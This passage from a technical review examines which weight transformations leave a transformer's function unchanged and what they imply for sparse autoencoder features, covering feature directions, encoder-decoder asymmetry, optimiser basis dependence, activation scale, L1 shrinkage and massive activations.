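where gate_i comes from row i of one matrix and up_i from row i of the other. The second factor has no nonlinear function around it. Multiplying row i of the "up" matrix by any non-zero number c therefore multiplies the neuron's activation by c, and dividing the neuron's output weights by c cancels the effect. Since c can be negative, even the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention.

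The output matrix could undo a rotation that mixes neurons, but no change to the earlier weights could produce one, because their output passes through a nonlinear function (*GaugeQuant*, 2026). QuaRot applies such a rotation with an extra matrix multiplication while the model runs.

All these changes within heads and MLPs are independent of rotations of the residual stream. Rotating the stream doesn't change any query, key, value or neuron activation, and the changes inside a layer don't affect the stream. Theus and colleagues combined a rotation of the stream with reorderings of heads and neurons to align independently trained GPT-2 models. After alignment, interpolating linearly between the two models' weights raised the loss little or not at all. Part of the apparent difference between separately trained transformers therefore comes from rotations and reorderings that don't affect behaviour.

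### Is any invertible map allowed?

Cain makes the broader claim that neural representations in general are "defined only up to invertible linear transformations". If this were true of the residual stream, angles between features would be meaningless, since some invertible map can make any two different directions perpendicular.

Cain's proof assumes that the next step is linear, as it is for value vectors. The experiments also meet this condition. Cain transformed the last hidden layer of a small MLP trained on handwritten digits and of a small convolutional network trained on photographs, then compensated in the linear classifier that follows. The predictions stayed the same, as expected from the algebra, while cosine similarities changed. Neither experiment involved a transformer or a normalisation step.

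In a transformer's residual stream, the next step is RMSNorm. Suppose the stream becomes Dx and the next layer's weights become WD⁻¹, with the gains already folded into W. The layer then computes

W·D⁻¹·Dx / RMS(Dx) = Wx / RMS(Dx)

where the original was Wx / RMS(x). The weights have undone D, but the norm has divided by the wrong length. The error is a factor of RMS(x) / RMS(Dx), which generally differs from one input to the next, so no fixed matrix can correct it.

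Suppose D doubles the first of two coordinates. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have the same normalised vector before and after doubling, so the new weights must equal the old ones to preserve the layer's output on both. But the input (1, 1) has the normalised vector (1, 1) before doubling and (1.26, 0.63) afterwards, so a layer that uses both coordinates gives a different output.

The error factor is constant only if RMS(Dx) = c·RMS(x) for every x. D/c then preserves the length of every vector, so it is orthogonal. The only linear maps of the residual stream that keep the factor constant are therefore rotations and reflections combined with one overall scale, and these preserve the angles between vectors.

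A weaker version of Cain's claim holds for the residual stream. A linear classifier trained on the activations can compensate for any invertible D, so Dx contains the same linearly readable information as x. But the host model cannot compensate for every such D, so Cain's argument does not show that angles in the residual stream are arbitrary. The argument does apply fully to value vectors, and to queries and keys without RoPE.

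Sweeney notes that the signed-permutation theorem covers only transformations of the residual stream that pass through every norm layer in a regular way, so it does not rule out two quite different sets of weights computing the same function.

### A different scale at each depth

The overall factor c has to be the same at every layer, but Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, argues that for any positive numbers a_1, a_2, … there is a network with the same outputs whose stream after layer ℓ is a_ℓ·x_ℓ. If the original layer computes x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + y_ℓ, the new one has to compute

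a_ℓ·x_ℓ = (a_ℓ / a_(ℓ−1)) · (a_(ℓ−1)·x_(ℓ−1)) + a_ℓ·y_ℓ

Rescaling the output matrix produces the second term. The first requires multiplying the stream by a_ℓ / a_(ℓ−1) as it passes the layer, whereas a standard transformer carries the stream forward unchanged. Mazaheri acknowledges that the new network "is not the same architecture".

The argument is meant to rule out unreliable measurements. Mazaheri uses the Jacobian lens, which summarises how the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final stream by an average matrix of derivatives, J_ℓ. In a test on Qwen3.5-9B, the stream kept its scale before layer 20 and doubled from there on. The average diagonal entry of J doubled at layer 19, but no logit moved by more than 0.000014, so the size of J_ℓ changed without changing the model's behaviour. The lens's readout of likely words hardly moved, because the lens normalises the vector first.

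Rotations that differ between layers have the same status. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) point out in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* that these rotations require an extra matrix on each layer's skip connection.

Whether such changes count as symmetries depends on how much of the architecture is held fixed. Once extra parts are allowed, there is no natural limit on what can be added. If we may insert a matrix D⁻¹ before every RMSNorm step, the stream can be Dx for any invertible D, and Cain's broad claim becomes true. If the standard architecture is held fixed, the ratio between the stream's lengths at layers 10 and 20 is a definite property of the model, at least under the changes described here. But it is less robust than the ratio between the size of a layer's output and that of the stream when the two are added, because Mazaheri's rescaling multiplies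 both by a_ℓ and so leaves their ratio unchanged even in the wider family of networks.

### Allowed changes by site

The table assumes a fixed architecture in every row except the last. "Up to one factor" means that all lengths scale by the same factor.

| Site | Allowed changes | Angles preserved? | Lengths preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, gains folded into other weights | One rotation or reflection shared by all layers; one positive scale | Yes | Up to one factor |
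| Residual stream, RMSNorm gains kept | Reordering and sign flips of coordinates; one positive scale | Yes | Up to one factor |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm kept | Reordering of coordinates; one global sign; one positive scale | Yes | Up to one factor |
| Layer input after the norm | A separate non-zero scale for each coordinate | No | No |
| Values in a head | Any invertible map | No | No |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible map, with the opposite change for keys | No | No |
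| Queries and keys with RoPE | A rotation and scale for each pair of coordinates, with the reciprocal scale for keys | Only within a pair | No |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering; a positive scale for each neuron | No | No |
| GELU neurons | Reordering | Yes | Yes |
| Gated MLP neurons | Reordering; a non-zero scale for each neuron | No | No |
| Last hidden layer before a linear classifier, with no norm between | Any map that the earlier weights can produce, up to any invertible map if the layer is linear | No | No |
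| Residual stream with extra multipliers between layers | A separate positive scale for each layer | Yes | Only within a layer, up to one factor |

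## What happens to a feature's direction when the model is rewritten this way?

After the host model is rewritten, a researcher must either transform the SAE to match or train a new one. If the rewrite only rotates the activations, transforming the best SAE for the old activations gives the best SAE for the new ones. If it stretches the space, the transformed SAE may no longer be the best, so a new SAE may learn different features.

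### Rotating the SAE with the model

Suppose an orthogonal matrix R changes every activation from x to Rx. To match it, we leave the encoder biases alone and replace the other SAE parameters as follows:

W_enc → W_enc·Rᵀ, W_dec → R·W_dec, b_dec → R·b_dec

The pre-activations are then W_enc·Rᵀ·Rx + b_enc = W_enc·x + b_enc, so the code z is unchanged, whatever the activation function. The decoder returns R·W_dec·z + R·b_dec = R·x̂, so the error keeps its length. The lengths of the decoder's columns don't change either, so every sparsity penalty discussed so far keeps its value. Sweeney's proof for reorderings and sign flips uses only RRᵀ = I, so it covers every rotation.

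Because R is invertible, each SAE for the old activations corresponds to exactly one SAE for the new activations, with the same loss. Each decoder column d_i becomes R·d_i, so direction is equivariant. Multiplying the whole stream by a constant c doesn't change feature directions. With an L1 penalty, λ must be multiplied by c to keep the same balance between reconstruction error and sparsity, because the squared error grows by c² and the feature activations grow by c.

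The individual coordinates of a direction mean nothing on their own, because a rotation can turn any direction into any other. In the toy example, d3 = (0.6, 0.8) has two nonzero coordinates, but a 53-degree rotation turns it into (1, 0). Whether a feature is "concentrated in a few coordinates" therefore depends on how someone wrote the model down. If the RMSNorm gains stay in place, only reorderings and sign flips are possible. The number of large coordinates is then a property of the stored model, although their positions and signs are still arbitrary.

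### Checking coordinate names

Sweeney tested this with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. The vectors came from TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat and controlled sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. Sweeney randomly reordered the model's coordinates, flipped some of their signs and transformed the vectors to match. He then measured how much each vector shifted the log-probability margin between two kinds of continuation. On average, the shift differed from the original by less than 3 × 10⁻⁵.

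However, the lists of a vector's ten largest coordinates before and after the rewrite shared only between 0 and 0.05 entries on average. Two random lists of ten from 2,048 coordinates would share about 0.05, so knowing which coordinates were largest before did not help predict which would be largest after. In a similar check on four models, the lists of the ten coordinates with the highest attribution shared no entries until Sweeney mapped them back, and then all ten matched.

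The algebra predicts these results, so the tests mainly confirm that the transformation was correct. The tests used steering vectors instead of SAE latents, but a decoder column transforms the same way.

Signs matter as much as order. If someone reorders a vector's coordinates correctly but forgets the sign flips, its cosine with the correct vector is zero on average. For a vector spread evenly over 2,048 coordinates, the cosine typically differs from zero by only about 0.02, so the vector would end up almost perpendicular to the correct direction.

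### Moving a dictionary between trained models

Two models trained differently compute different functions, so no exact symmetry connects them. An SAE trained on one may still work on the other if their activations are similar enough. Sweeney trained a TopK SAE with 6,144 latents on layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a copy of that model trained further on mathematics. In the table, an error of 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation.

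| SAE and model | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| Original SAE on the base model | 0.301 |
| Same SAE on the Math model, coordinates left alone | 0.673 |
| Same SAE, with a fitted reordering | 0.817 |
| Same SAE, with fitted reordering and sign flips | 0.942 |
| Same SAE, with a fitted rotation | 1.115 |
| New SAE trained on the Math model | 0.329 |

Leaving the coordinates alone worked best, probably because further training had barely moved them. When Sweeney matched coordinates by correlation, 96% paired with their own former position. But leaving them alone still more than doubled the error, and the fitted rotation did worse than predicting the average. Leaving the coordinates alone is a rotation by zero degrees, so the fitted rotation should have matched the activations at least as well on the text used to fit it. It may have fit noise in that text, or matched the activations well overall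 while disturbing directions that the encoder needs.

A single direction transferred better than the whole dictionary did. A sentiment vector from the base model, used unchanged in the Math model, had 69% of the effect of a vector built from the Math model itself.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports much better results for rotations between nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. An SAE from one model mostly failed on the others, often doing worse than predicting the average activation every time. With a fitted rotation between the models, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

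The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the reconstruction figures. After the rotation, a latent's activity in one model had an average correlation of only 0.25–0.44 with its activity in another. In a smaller model that McCann also studied, the SAE explained 94–98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the directions of large variance.

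Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which came from separate training runs, and avoided this problem by giving every coordinate the same variance. A fitted rotation then explained 15% of the variance on new text, and an unrestricted linear map explained 47%. The two models also had different training data, so this result is not exactly comparable with McCann's. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a rotation will generally turn one model's features into another's.

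### The encoder and decoder directions can separate

At some places in a transformer, such as a layer's input after the norm, the allowed changes include maps that stretch the space. Let A be any invertible matrix that changes x to Ax. The decoder column d must become Ad, since it is part of the reconstruction. The encoder row w has to give the same pre-activation on the new input as on the old one, which requires

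w′·(Ax) = w·x for every x, and therefore w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

For a rotation, (A⁻¹)ᵀ equals A, so the encoder row w and decoder column d turn together. For other choices of A, the angle between them can change. Suppose w = d = (0.6, 0.8) and A doubles the first coordinate. The decoder column becomes (1.2, 0.8), turning towards the first axis, and the encoder row becomes (0.3, 0.8), turning away from it. They are now 36 degrees apart. If A instead multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the angle is 78 degrees. Their dot product is 1 in all three cases, because w′·d′ = w·A⁻¹Ad = w·d.

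"The direction of a feature" can therefore mean either the direction that the latent writes (its decoder column) or the direction that it reads (its encoder row). Steering vectors and differences between average activations transform like decoder columns. The weights of a linear classifier and the gradient of an output with respect to the activations transform like encoder rows. Readers can't convert a reported direction without knowing which kind it is.

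Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) use the distinction in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* to move SAEs from small models to larger ones of the same family. They fit one map from the large model's activations down to the small model's, and another back up. The new encoder combines the old encoder with the downward map, and the new decoder combines the old decoder with the upward map. Because the models have different dimensions, the two maps cannot be exact inverses.

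The transferred SAEs performed worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because they could only read and write within a subspace of the smaller model's dimension. But they were good starting points for training. On Pythia-160M, training from a transferred SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used to fit the maps.

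### Stretching changes the error that training minimises

Transforming an SAE by A preserves its code but not its loss. If e = x − x̂ is the error on the original activation, the squared error on the stretched one is

‖Ae‖² = eᵀ(AᵀA)e

For a rotation, AᵀA is the identity and the loss doesn't change. Otherwise, AᵀA makes errors in some directions count more than errors in others. The sparsity penalty can change too, because stretching alters the lengths of the decoder columns. A penalty on z_i·‖d_i‖ becomes a penalty on z_i·‖A·d_i‖.

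This can change which features an SAE learns. Suppose two features are equally common, never occur together and lie along the two axes, with strengths 1 and 1.5. An SAE with only one latent and no biases can't reconstruct both. Missing the first adds 1² = 1 to the squared error each time it occurs, and missing the second adds 1.5² = 2.25, so the SAE with the lowest error learns the second. If A doubles the first coordinate, missing the first feature adds 2² = 4 and missing the second still adds 2.25, so the SAE with the lowest error now learns the first.

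Folding RMSNorm gains into other weights can have the same effect. SAEs trained on a layer's normalised input before and after folding minimise different errors, even though the model computes the same function. In the residual stream, the only allowed changes are rotations and one overall scale, so the relative penalty on errors in different directions is the same in every version of the model.

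### When the reconstruction is exact

The weighting has no effect when the reconstruction error is zero. Suppose that x = Dz exactly, with k-sparse codes z, and that the data meet the conditions under which Hillar and Sommer prove the dictionary unique up to order and scale. Stretching the data by A gives Ax = (AD)z. The new dictionary AD still satisfies the spark condition, because multiplying by an invertible matrix keeps linearly independent columns independent.

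Now suppose another dictionary B reconstructs the stretched data from k-sparse codes z′, so that Ax = Bz′. Multiplying by A⁻¹ gives x = (A⁻¹B)z′, so A⁻¹B reconstructs the original data from the same codes. By uniqueness, A⁻¹B equals D up to order and scale, so B equals AD up to order and scale. The data therefore determine the dictionary in either set of coordinates, and the codes match up to order and scale. A new SAE that found the exact solution would learn the same features, however strongly A stretched the space.

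With noise, A can make recovery much harder. Stretching one coordinate by a factor of 14 turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into directions with a cosine of 0.99. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee tolerates much less error when two columns are this close to parallel. Real SAEs have substantial errors, so the features they learn can depend on the weighting.

### How much does the weighting matter in practice?

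Ordinary squared error already gives some directions much more weight than others. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models and found that these values put 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE can therefore score well by reconstructing PC1 and little else. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

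They also found that TopK SAEs rebuild PC1 from different latents with each seed. Two columns of length 1 that point 60 degrees to either side of PC1 sum to a unit vector along it, because their sideways parts cancel. When a TopK SAE has active latents to spare, training doesn't favor one aligned latent over such a pair. In each model, 38–106 latents were only partly aligned with PC1 in this way, and at most 2.6% of them reappeared with another seed.

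An L1 penalty is lower for the aligned latent, which needs an activation of only 1, than for the pair, which needs a total of 2. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 increased the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred between seeds from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by how much the host model's prediction loss rose when they removed that latent.

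Removing PC1 from the activations before training and adding it back to the SAE's output is an extreme case of reweighting, in which errors along PC1 have zero weight in the training loss. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. But across all latents, agreement between seeds stayed between 44% and 68%. The weighting strongly affected the latents with the largest effects but does not explain most of the disagreement between seeds.

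Whitening is a milder form of stretching that gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening. For TopK SAEs, whitening raised the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent from 75.4% to 80.9%, but lowered explained variance from 83.7% to 79.4%. Results for ReLU SAEs were similar.

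It is unclear how much of this comes from the error metric. Sarawatula and Klindt describe reversing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, which would leave the metric unchanged. The differences would then come from the sparsity penalty, the rule about column lengths or the course of training. But Sarawatula and Klindt also suggest that explained variance fell because whitening gives noisy directions equal importance. That explanation fits better if the error was measured on the whitened activations.

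Researchers ultimately want to recover the strengths of the true features, but no choice of A makes the loss measure error in those strengths. Cui and colleagues point out that an SAE minimises error in the activations instead. If x = Ds, where s holds the strengths, an error e in s adds eᵀ(DᵀD)e to the loss, so the overlaps between features also weight the error. Cui and colleagues propose reweighting the loss to reduce the gap between the two measures of error, which disappears without reweighting only when the SAE recovers the features perfectly.

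### Sign and zero point

Most SAEs allow only non-negative latent activations, which fixes the sign of each latent's decoder direction. If the decoder column were reversed, the latent's activation would have to be negative to produce the same contribution. Reflecting the host model's coordinates does not change this, because the column is reflected along with the model's activations and the latent still fires on the same inputs.

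The disadvantage is that an SAE may need two latents for one axis, such as one for positive sentiment and one for negative. Nelson and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and co-authors that trained dictionaries often contain such opposing pairs. Zhu and co-authors proposed AbsTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. With k = 1 and pre-activations of 1.2, −3 and 0.5, TopK keeps 1.2 and AbsTopK keeps −3. One latent can then cover both ends of an axis, but the sign of its direction becomes arbitrary again, as in ICA.

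The decoder bias b_dec is the point to which an SAE adds its features' contributions. If every activation shifts by a fixed vector t, adding t to b_dec and subtracting W_enc·t from b_enc leaves the code, the error and the decoder columns, which are the feature directions, unchanged. But for fixed data, different choices of b_dec can favour different directions.

Suppose the activation is always either d or −d, each half the time. With a bias of zero, an SAE with non-negative latent activations needs two latents, one along d and one along −d. With a bias of −d, it needs only one latent, which points along d and has activation 2 when it fires. With a bias of d, the single latent points along −d. All three versions reconstruct the activation exactly. An L0 penalty is lower for the two versions with one latent, because that latent is active only half the time, but it is the same for both. If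 one value were more common, the penalty would be lowest with the bias set to that value.

A latent that never switches off has an arbitrary zero point, even when its direction is fixed. If its activation always lies between 3 and 5, we can subtract 3 from its encoder bias and add 3 times its decoder direction to the decoder bias. A ReLU SAE then gives the same reconstructions with activations between 0 and 2, and its L1 penalty is lower. For a latent that is usually off, the same change would produce errors, so the data constrain its zero point more.

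### Does training respect the symmetry?

Training can reach solutions that are not equivalent even when the losses are equal. Under plain gradient descent, if one run starts from a rotated copy of another's weights and uses correspondingly rotated data, the two remain rotated copies at every step. Adam, which SAE builders also use, breaks this correspondence because it scales each coordinate of the gradient separately.

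Adam's first step has the same size in every coordinate. If the gradient is (3, 1), the step is along (1, 1). If we rotate the same problem by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (1.4, 2.8), and Adam again steps along (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives a step along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the step Adam took without the rotation.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this by training pairs of transformers that initially differed only by a rotation inside each attention head that does not affect their outputs. The pairs remained equivalent under gradient descent, apart from tiny numerical differences, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56% in relative size.

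The choice of algorithm can also determine which of several perfect solutions training reaches. In another experiment, Singh used nine algorithms to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix from measurements that many matrices fit. The four that work the same way in rotated coordinates recovered the true matrix with an average error below 0.3 at their best settings, while Adam's error was at least 0.56 at every setting that fitted the data. SAE training also often has many solutions that are nearly equally good, so the choice of coordinates could influence which features it finds.

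How well a host model trains also depends on the coordinates Adam uses. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse when Adam worked on randomly rotated parameters. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating all the parameters together hurt training more than rotating each layer separately.

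Adam may also cause the unusually large coordinates in the residual stream, as Anthropic tentatively proposed. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports this idea with OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that computes its running averages in rotated coordinates. Transformers trained with it had almost no outlier activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that removing outlier coordinates from an ordinary trained model reduces its performance. This doesn't show that the model needs the coordinates themselves, because deleting a coordinate also deletes a direction that the model uses. Rotating the model spreads the large values over many coordinates but keeps that direction, along with PC1's share of the variance.

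None of these experiments trained an SAE on rotated activations. To test directly whether the choice of coordinates affects the features learned with Adam, one could train several SAEs on the original activations and several on a rotated copy, then rotate the second group's feature directions back. If SAEs from different groups agreed less than SAEs from the same group, the choice of coordinates would matter. If they agreed equally well, the rotation symmetry of the loss would also hold for training in practice.

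## What does the size of a feature's activation mean?

The size of a latent's activation can change without any change to the host model, because an SAE can produce the same contribution from a large activation and a short decoder column or from a small activation and a long one. Researchers often quote activations as plain numbers, so readers need to know how much of each number comes from the data.

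### Rescaling one latent

Take a ReLU latent with encoder row w, bias b and decoder column d. Its activation is z = ReLU(w·x + b). If we multiply w and b by a positive number c, the new activation is

ReLU(c·w·x + c·b) = c·ReLU(w·x + b) = c·z

Multiplying a latent's activation z by c and dividing its decoder vector d by c leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged, because (c·z)·(d/c) = z·d. Each latent can have its own c, so an SAE with 131,000 latents has 131,000 free scales.

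Suppose a latent responds mostly to French, and we record its activation on three French tokens and three English ones. The table shows the effect of setting c = 10.

| Quantity | Original | With c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the French tokens | 4, 3, 1 | 40, 30, 10 |
| Activations on the English tokens | 2, 0, 0 | 20, 0, 0 |
| Length of the decoder column | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average activation when the latent fires | 2.5 | 25 |
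| L1 penalty, summed over the six tokens | 10 | 100 |
| Length of the vector added by raising the activation by 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Length of the contribution on the first token | 4 | 4 |
| Tokens on which the latent fires | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Activation on the second token, as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance that a random French token has a higher activation than a random English one | 8/9 | 8/9 |

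Rescaling does not change the quantities in the last four rows: the contribution, the support (and so the firing frequency), the activation relative to the latent's own maximum, and how well the latent separates two classes. It doesn't change attribution either, because attribution depends on the activation and column only through the contribution.

Rescaling a latent also doesn't affect a classifier built on it if the classifier's weight is fitted to the rescaled values. Gao and colleagues tested SAEs on 61 yes-or-no tasks by fitting a weight and an offset to each latent. If the latent's values grow tenfold, a weight ten times smaller gives the same predictions. With a fixed cutoff such as "activation above 5", the same rescaling can change the results. The maximum activation also needs care, since it depends on which texts the researcher searched, and one extreme token can change it.

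### Why SAE builders fix the scale

The L1 penalty in the table rises with c, so training could push it toward zero by making c smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that the same rescaling can reduce any smooth penalty whose minimum is at zero, and that adding layers to the decoder generally does not prevent this. Rescaling does not change an L0 penalty, which only counts active latents.

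The usual remedies are to hold every decoder column at length 1 or to penalise z_i·‖d_i‖. Gerasimov and colleagues keep the columns at length 1 by dividing each one by its length during training, and remove the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten the column. Conerly and colleagues switched from unit-length columns to penalising z_i·‖d_i‖, and considered this the most important change to their training method. Their earlier method often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in large SAEs.

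Both remedies give the same number. If a column has length 0.1 and the activation is 40, rescaling the column to length 1 makes the activation 4, which is the length of the contribution. The contribution's length does not depend on the arbitrary rule that columns have length 1.

As the toy example showed, rescaling one latent in a TopK SAE can also push another out of the top k. Some implementations prevent this by multiplying each pre-activation by the length of its decoder column before comparing latents.

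### The units of the input

Even with unit-length columns, an activation has the units of the SAE's input vector. Multiplying the whole residual stream by a constant doesn't change the host model's behaviour, but it multiplies every feature's contribution by that constant. An activation of 4 therefore means little unless we know the typical length of the inputs.

Conerly and colleagues multiply all activations in a dataset by one number so that their average length is √n, where n is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, the average length is 64, so a contribution of length 4 is about 6% of the average. They rescale so that the same λ has the same meaning for host models of different sizes.

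Gao and colleagues instead normalise each token separately, subtracting the average of its coordinates and then scaling the vector to length 1. Suppose two tokens have centred vectors that point in the same direction, with lengths of 50 and 3,000. Per-token normalisation makes them identical, so they produce the same code. With a single constant for the whole dataset, a latent with no bias would fire 60 times as strongly on the longer one. The per-token activation gives the contribution relative to the token's length, while dataset-wide scaling preserves differences in length between tokens.

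If an SAE was trained on s·x, where s is a dataset-wide constant, we can fold s into its weights after training. Multiplying the encoder by s and dividing the decoder by s lets the SAE accept x directly. Restoring the decoder columns to length 1 then divides every activation by s, so with s = 0.02, an activation of 3 becomes 150. Gerasimov and colleagues make a conversion of this kind after training. Per-token normalisation cannot be folded into fixed weights, because each token needs a different factor.

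Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for an open-source SAE library, lists normalisation as a user setting. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend recording how a study centred and scaled its inputs, how long its decoder columns are, and how it converts steering strength into a change in the host model's activations. Adding 1 to a latent's activation may be a large intervention in one SAE and a tiny one in another.

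### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes activations too small even when the scale is fixed and the right latents fire. Suppose one latent with a unit-length column should have activation a. If its contribution does not overlap with any other, its part of the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, every active latent is therefore 0.2 too small. This reduces a correct activation of 5 by 4%, to 4.8, but reduces a correct activation of 0.5 by 40%, to 0.3.

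Shrinkage therefore distorts ratios as well as absolute sizes. If 5 is the latent's maximum, the weaker activation should be 10% of the maximum, but the SAE gives 6.25%. Expressing an activation as a fraction of its maximum makes it independent of the choice of c but does not remove this bias.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by freezing a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then searching for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, these activations were larger on average than the encoder's own. For TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, they were not consistently larger or smaller. Using the best activations improved reconstruction for both kinds of SAE but closed only part of the gap between them.

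Part of the gap may remain because the L1 penalty also affects what the SAE learns. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that correcting the activations afterwards does not fully repair an SAE trained with the penalty, because the penalty may have made its encoder and decoder directions worse. Their gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first calculation.

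"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compared the overall size of reconstructions with the size that would minimise error, using a ratio that equals 1 when there is no bias. The ratio was about 1 for gated SAEs. For ordinary ReLU SAEs it was below 1, and it fell as the sparsity penalty λ increased. At typical settings, gated SAEs also needed half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction.

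### A few enormous coordinates

A feature's activation can also be much too large. Massive activations put most of the residual stream's variance along one direction, PC1, and TopK SAEs often reconstruct the component along PC1 by adding latents whose components perpendicular to it cancel.

Suppose a token has a component of 3,000 along PC1, and two latents point 60 degrees to either side of PC1. To reconstruct this component, each latent needs an activation of 3,000, which contributes 1,500 along PC1 and about 2,600 sideways. The two sideways contributions cancel. Someone who looked at either activation alone would see a very strong feature, although most of its contribution corresponds to nothing in the input.

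Removing one of these latents can badly damage the host model's predictions, because nothing then cancels the part of the other latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. Delisle and Tan tested this on four models by removing only that part of each important latent's contribution. The average damage was 88–100% of that from removing the whole contribution. In the five worst-affected models, 43.5–48 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match in another training run, compared with 19–27 of 50 latents chosen at random. A latent with a large activation and a large measured effect can therefore be specific to one training run.

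The same imbalance makes reconstruction look better than it is. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, then

total error ≈ (1 − w) × error outside PC1

where both errors are fractions of the relevant variance. In GPT-2, w is 0.97 and the error outside PC1 is about 14%, so the total error is only about 0.4%.

Removing PC1 before training and adding it back afterwards, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, also freed latents for other uses. In ordinary SAEs for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations had directions at least slightly aligned with PC1. Replacing the host model's activations with reconstructions harmed its predictions up to 44% less with bypass than without.

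Bypass stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component, so Delisle and Tan also tested it with 63 active latents instead of 64. With 63, Bypass kept 68–80% of the improvement in reconstruction outside PC1 on three models and 99.4% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

Per-token normalisation weakens the problem without removing PC1. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error in the original units, but only 1.03 times in the normalised units used for training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations occur mainly at the first token, and leaving that token out reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% when the first token is left out.

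### Scoring latents by direction

An ordinary encoder row responds to a token's length as well as its direction. If two tokens point the same way and one is 16 times as long, w·x is 16 times as large. An RMSNorm step would remove this difference before the next layer. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested an encoder that reduces it, using the pre-activation

s_i(x) = e^β·‖x‖^a·cos(x, w_i) + b_i

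where x is measured from the decoder bias and training chooses the exponent a. If a is 1, this is an ordinary encoder with unit-length rows and one overall scale. If a is 0, length has no effect. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens and BatchTopK with an average of 80 active latents.

Training settled on an exponent of about 0.26, so a token 16 times as long produces a score only about twice as high, apart from the bias. In a version with a separate exponent for each latent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Both versions explained about 77% of the variance, as did the ordinary SAE. The main difference appeared in classifiers that use a single latent, on eight datasets:

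| Encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7% |
| One learned exponent | 80.8% |
| One exponent per latent | 81.3% |

Most of the gain came from latents that the ordinary SAE lacked. Naihin and Stambler matched 8,661 of the ordinary SAE's latents with latents in the new SAE that had similar directions and activity. The ordinary SAE's other 55,789 live latents fired mainly on tokens with long vectors, and 86% of their activations were on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, so tokens with long vectors can leave fewer activations for tokens with short ones. When both SAEs could use only their matched latents, the gap in accuracy fell from 14.9 points to 2.0.

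Tokens with longer activation vectors produce larger gradients during training, but this seems to explain little of the gap. Reweighting the ordinary SAE's loss to equalise the gradients closed at most 6.8% of it. The advantage also persisted with per-token TopK, so competition between tokens cannot be the only cause.

The length of x still matters. Fixing the exponent at zero made training collapse, because the decoder has to reproduce x at its full length. For the quarter of tokens with the longest inputs, the new SAE's reconstructions were only 0.55 times as long as the inputs, while the ordinary SAE's were 9.5 times as long. The 9.5 figure is hard to reconcile with 77% explained variance unless a few extremely long inputs dominate the total variance.

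The gain was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, at 3.4 points, and disappeared in deep layers of models with LayerNorm. The ordinary SAE was 3.5 points better on sentiment. Descriptions of latents written by language models were about equally accurate for both kinds of SAE, so the latents that fire on long tokens may represent something the eight datasets do not test.

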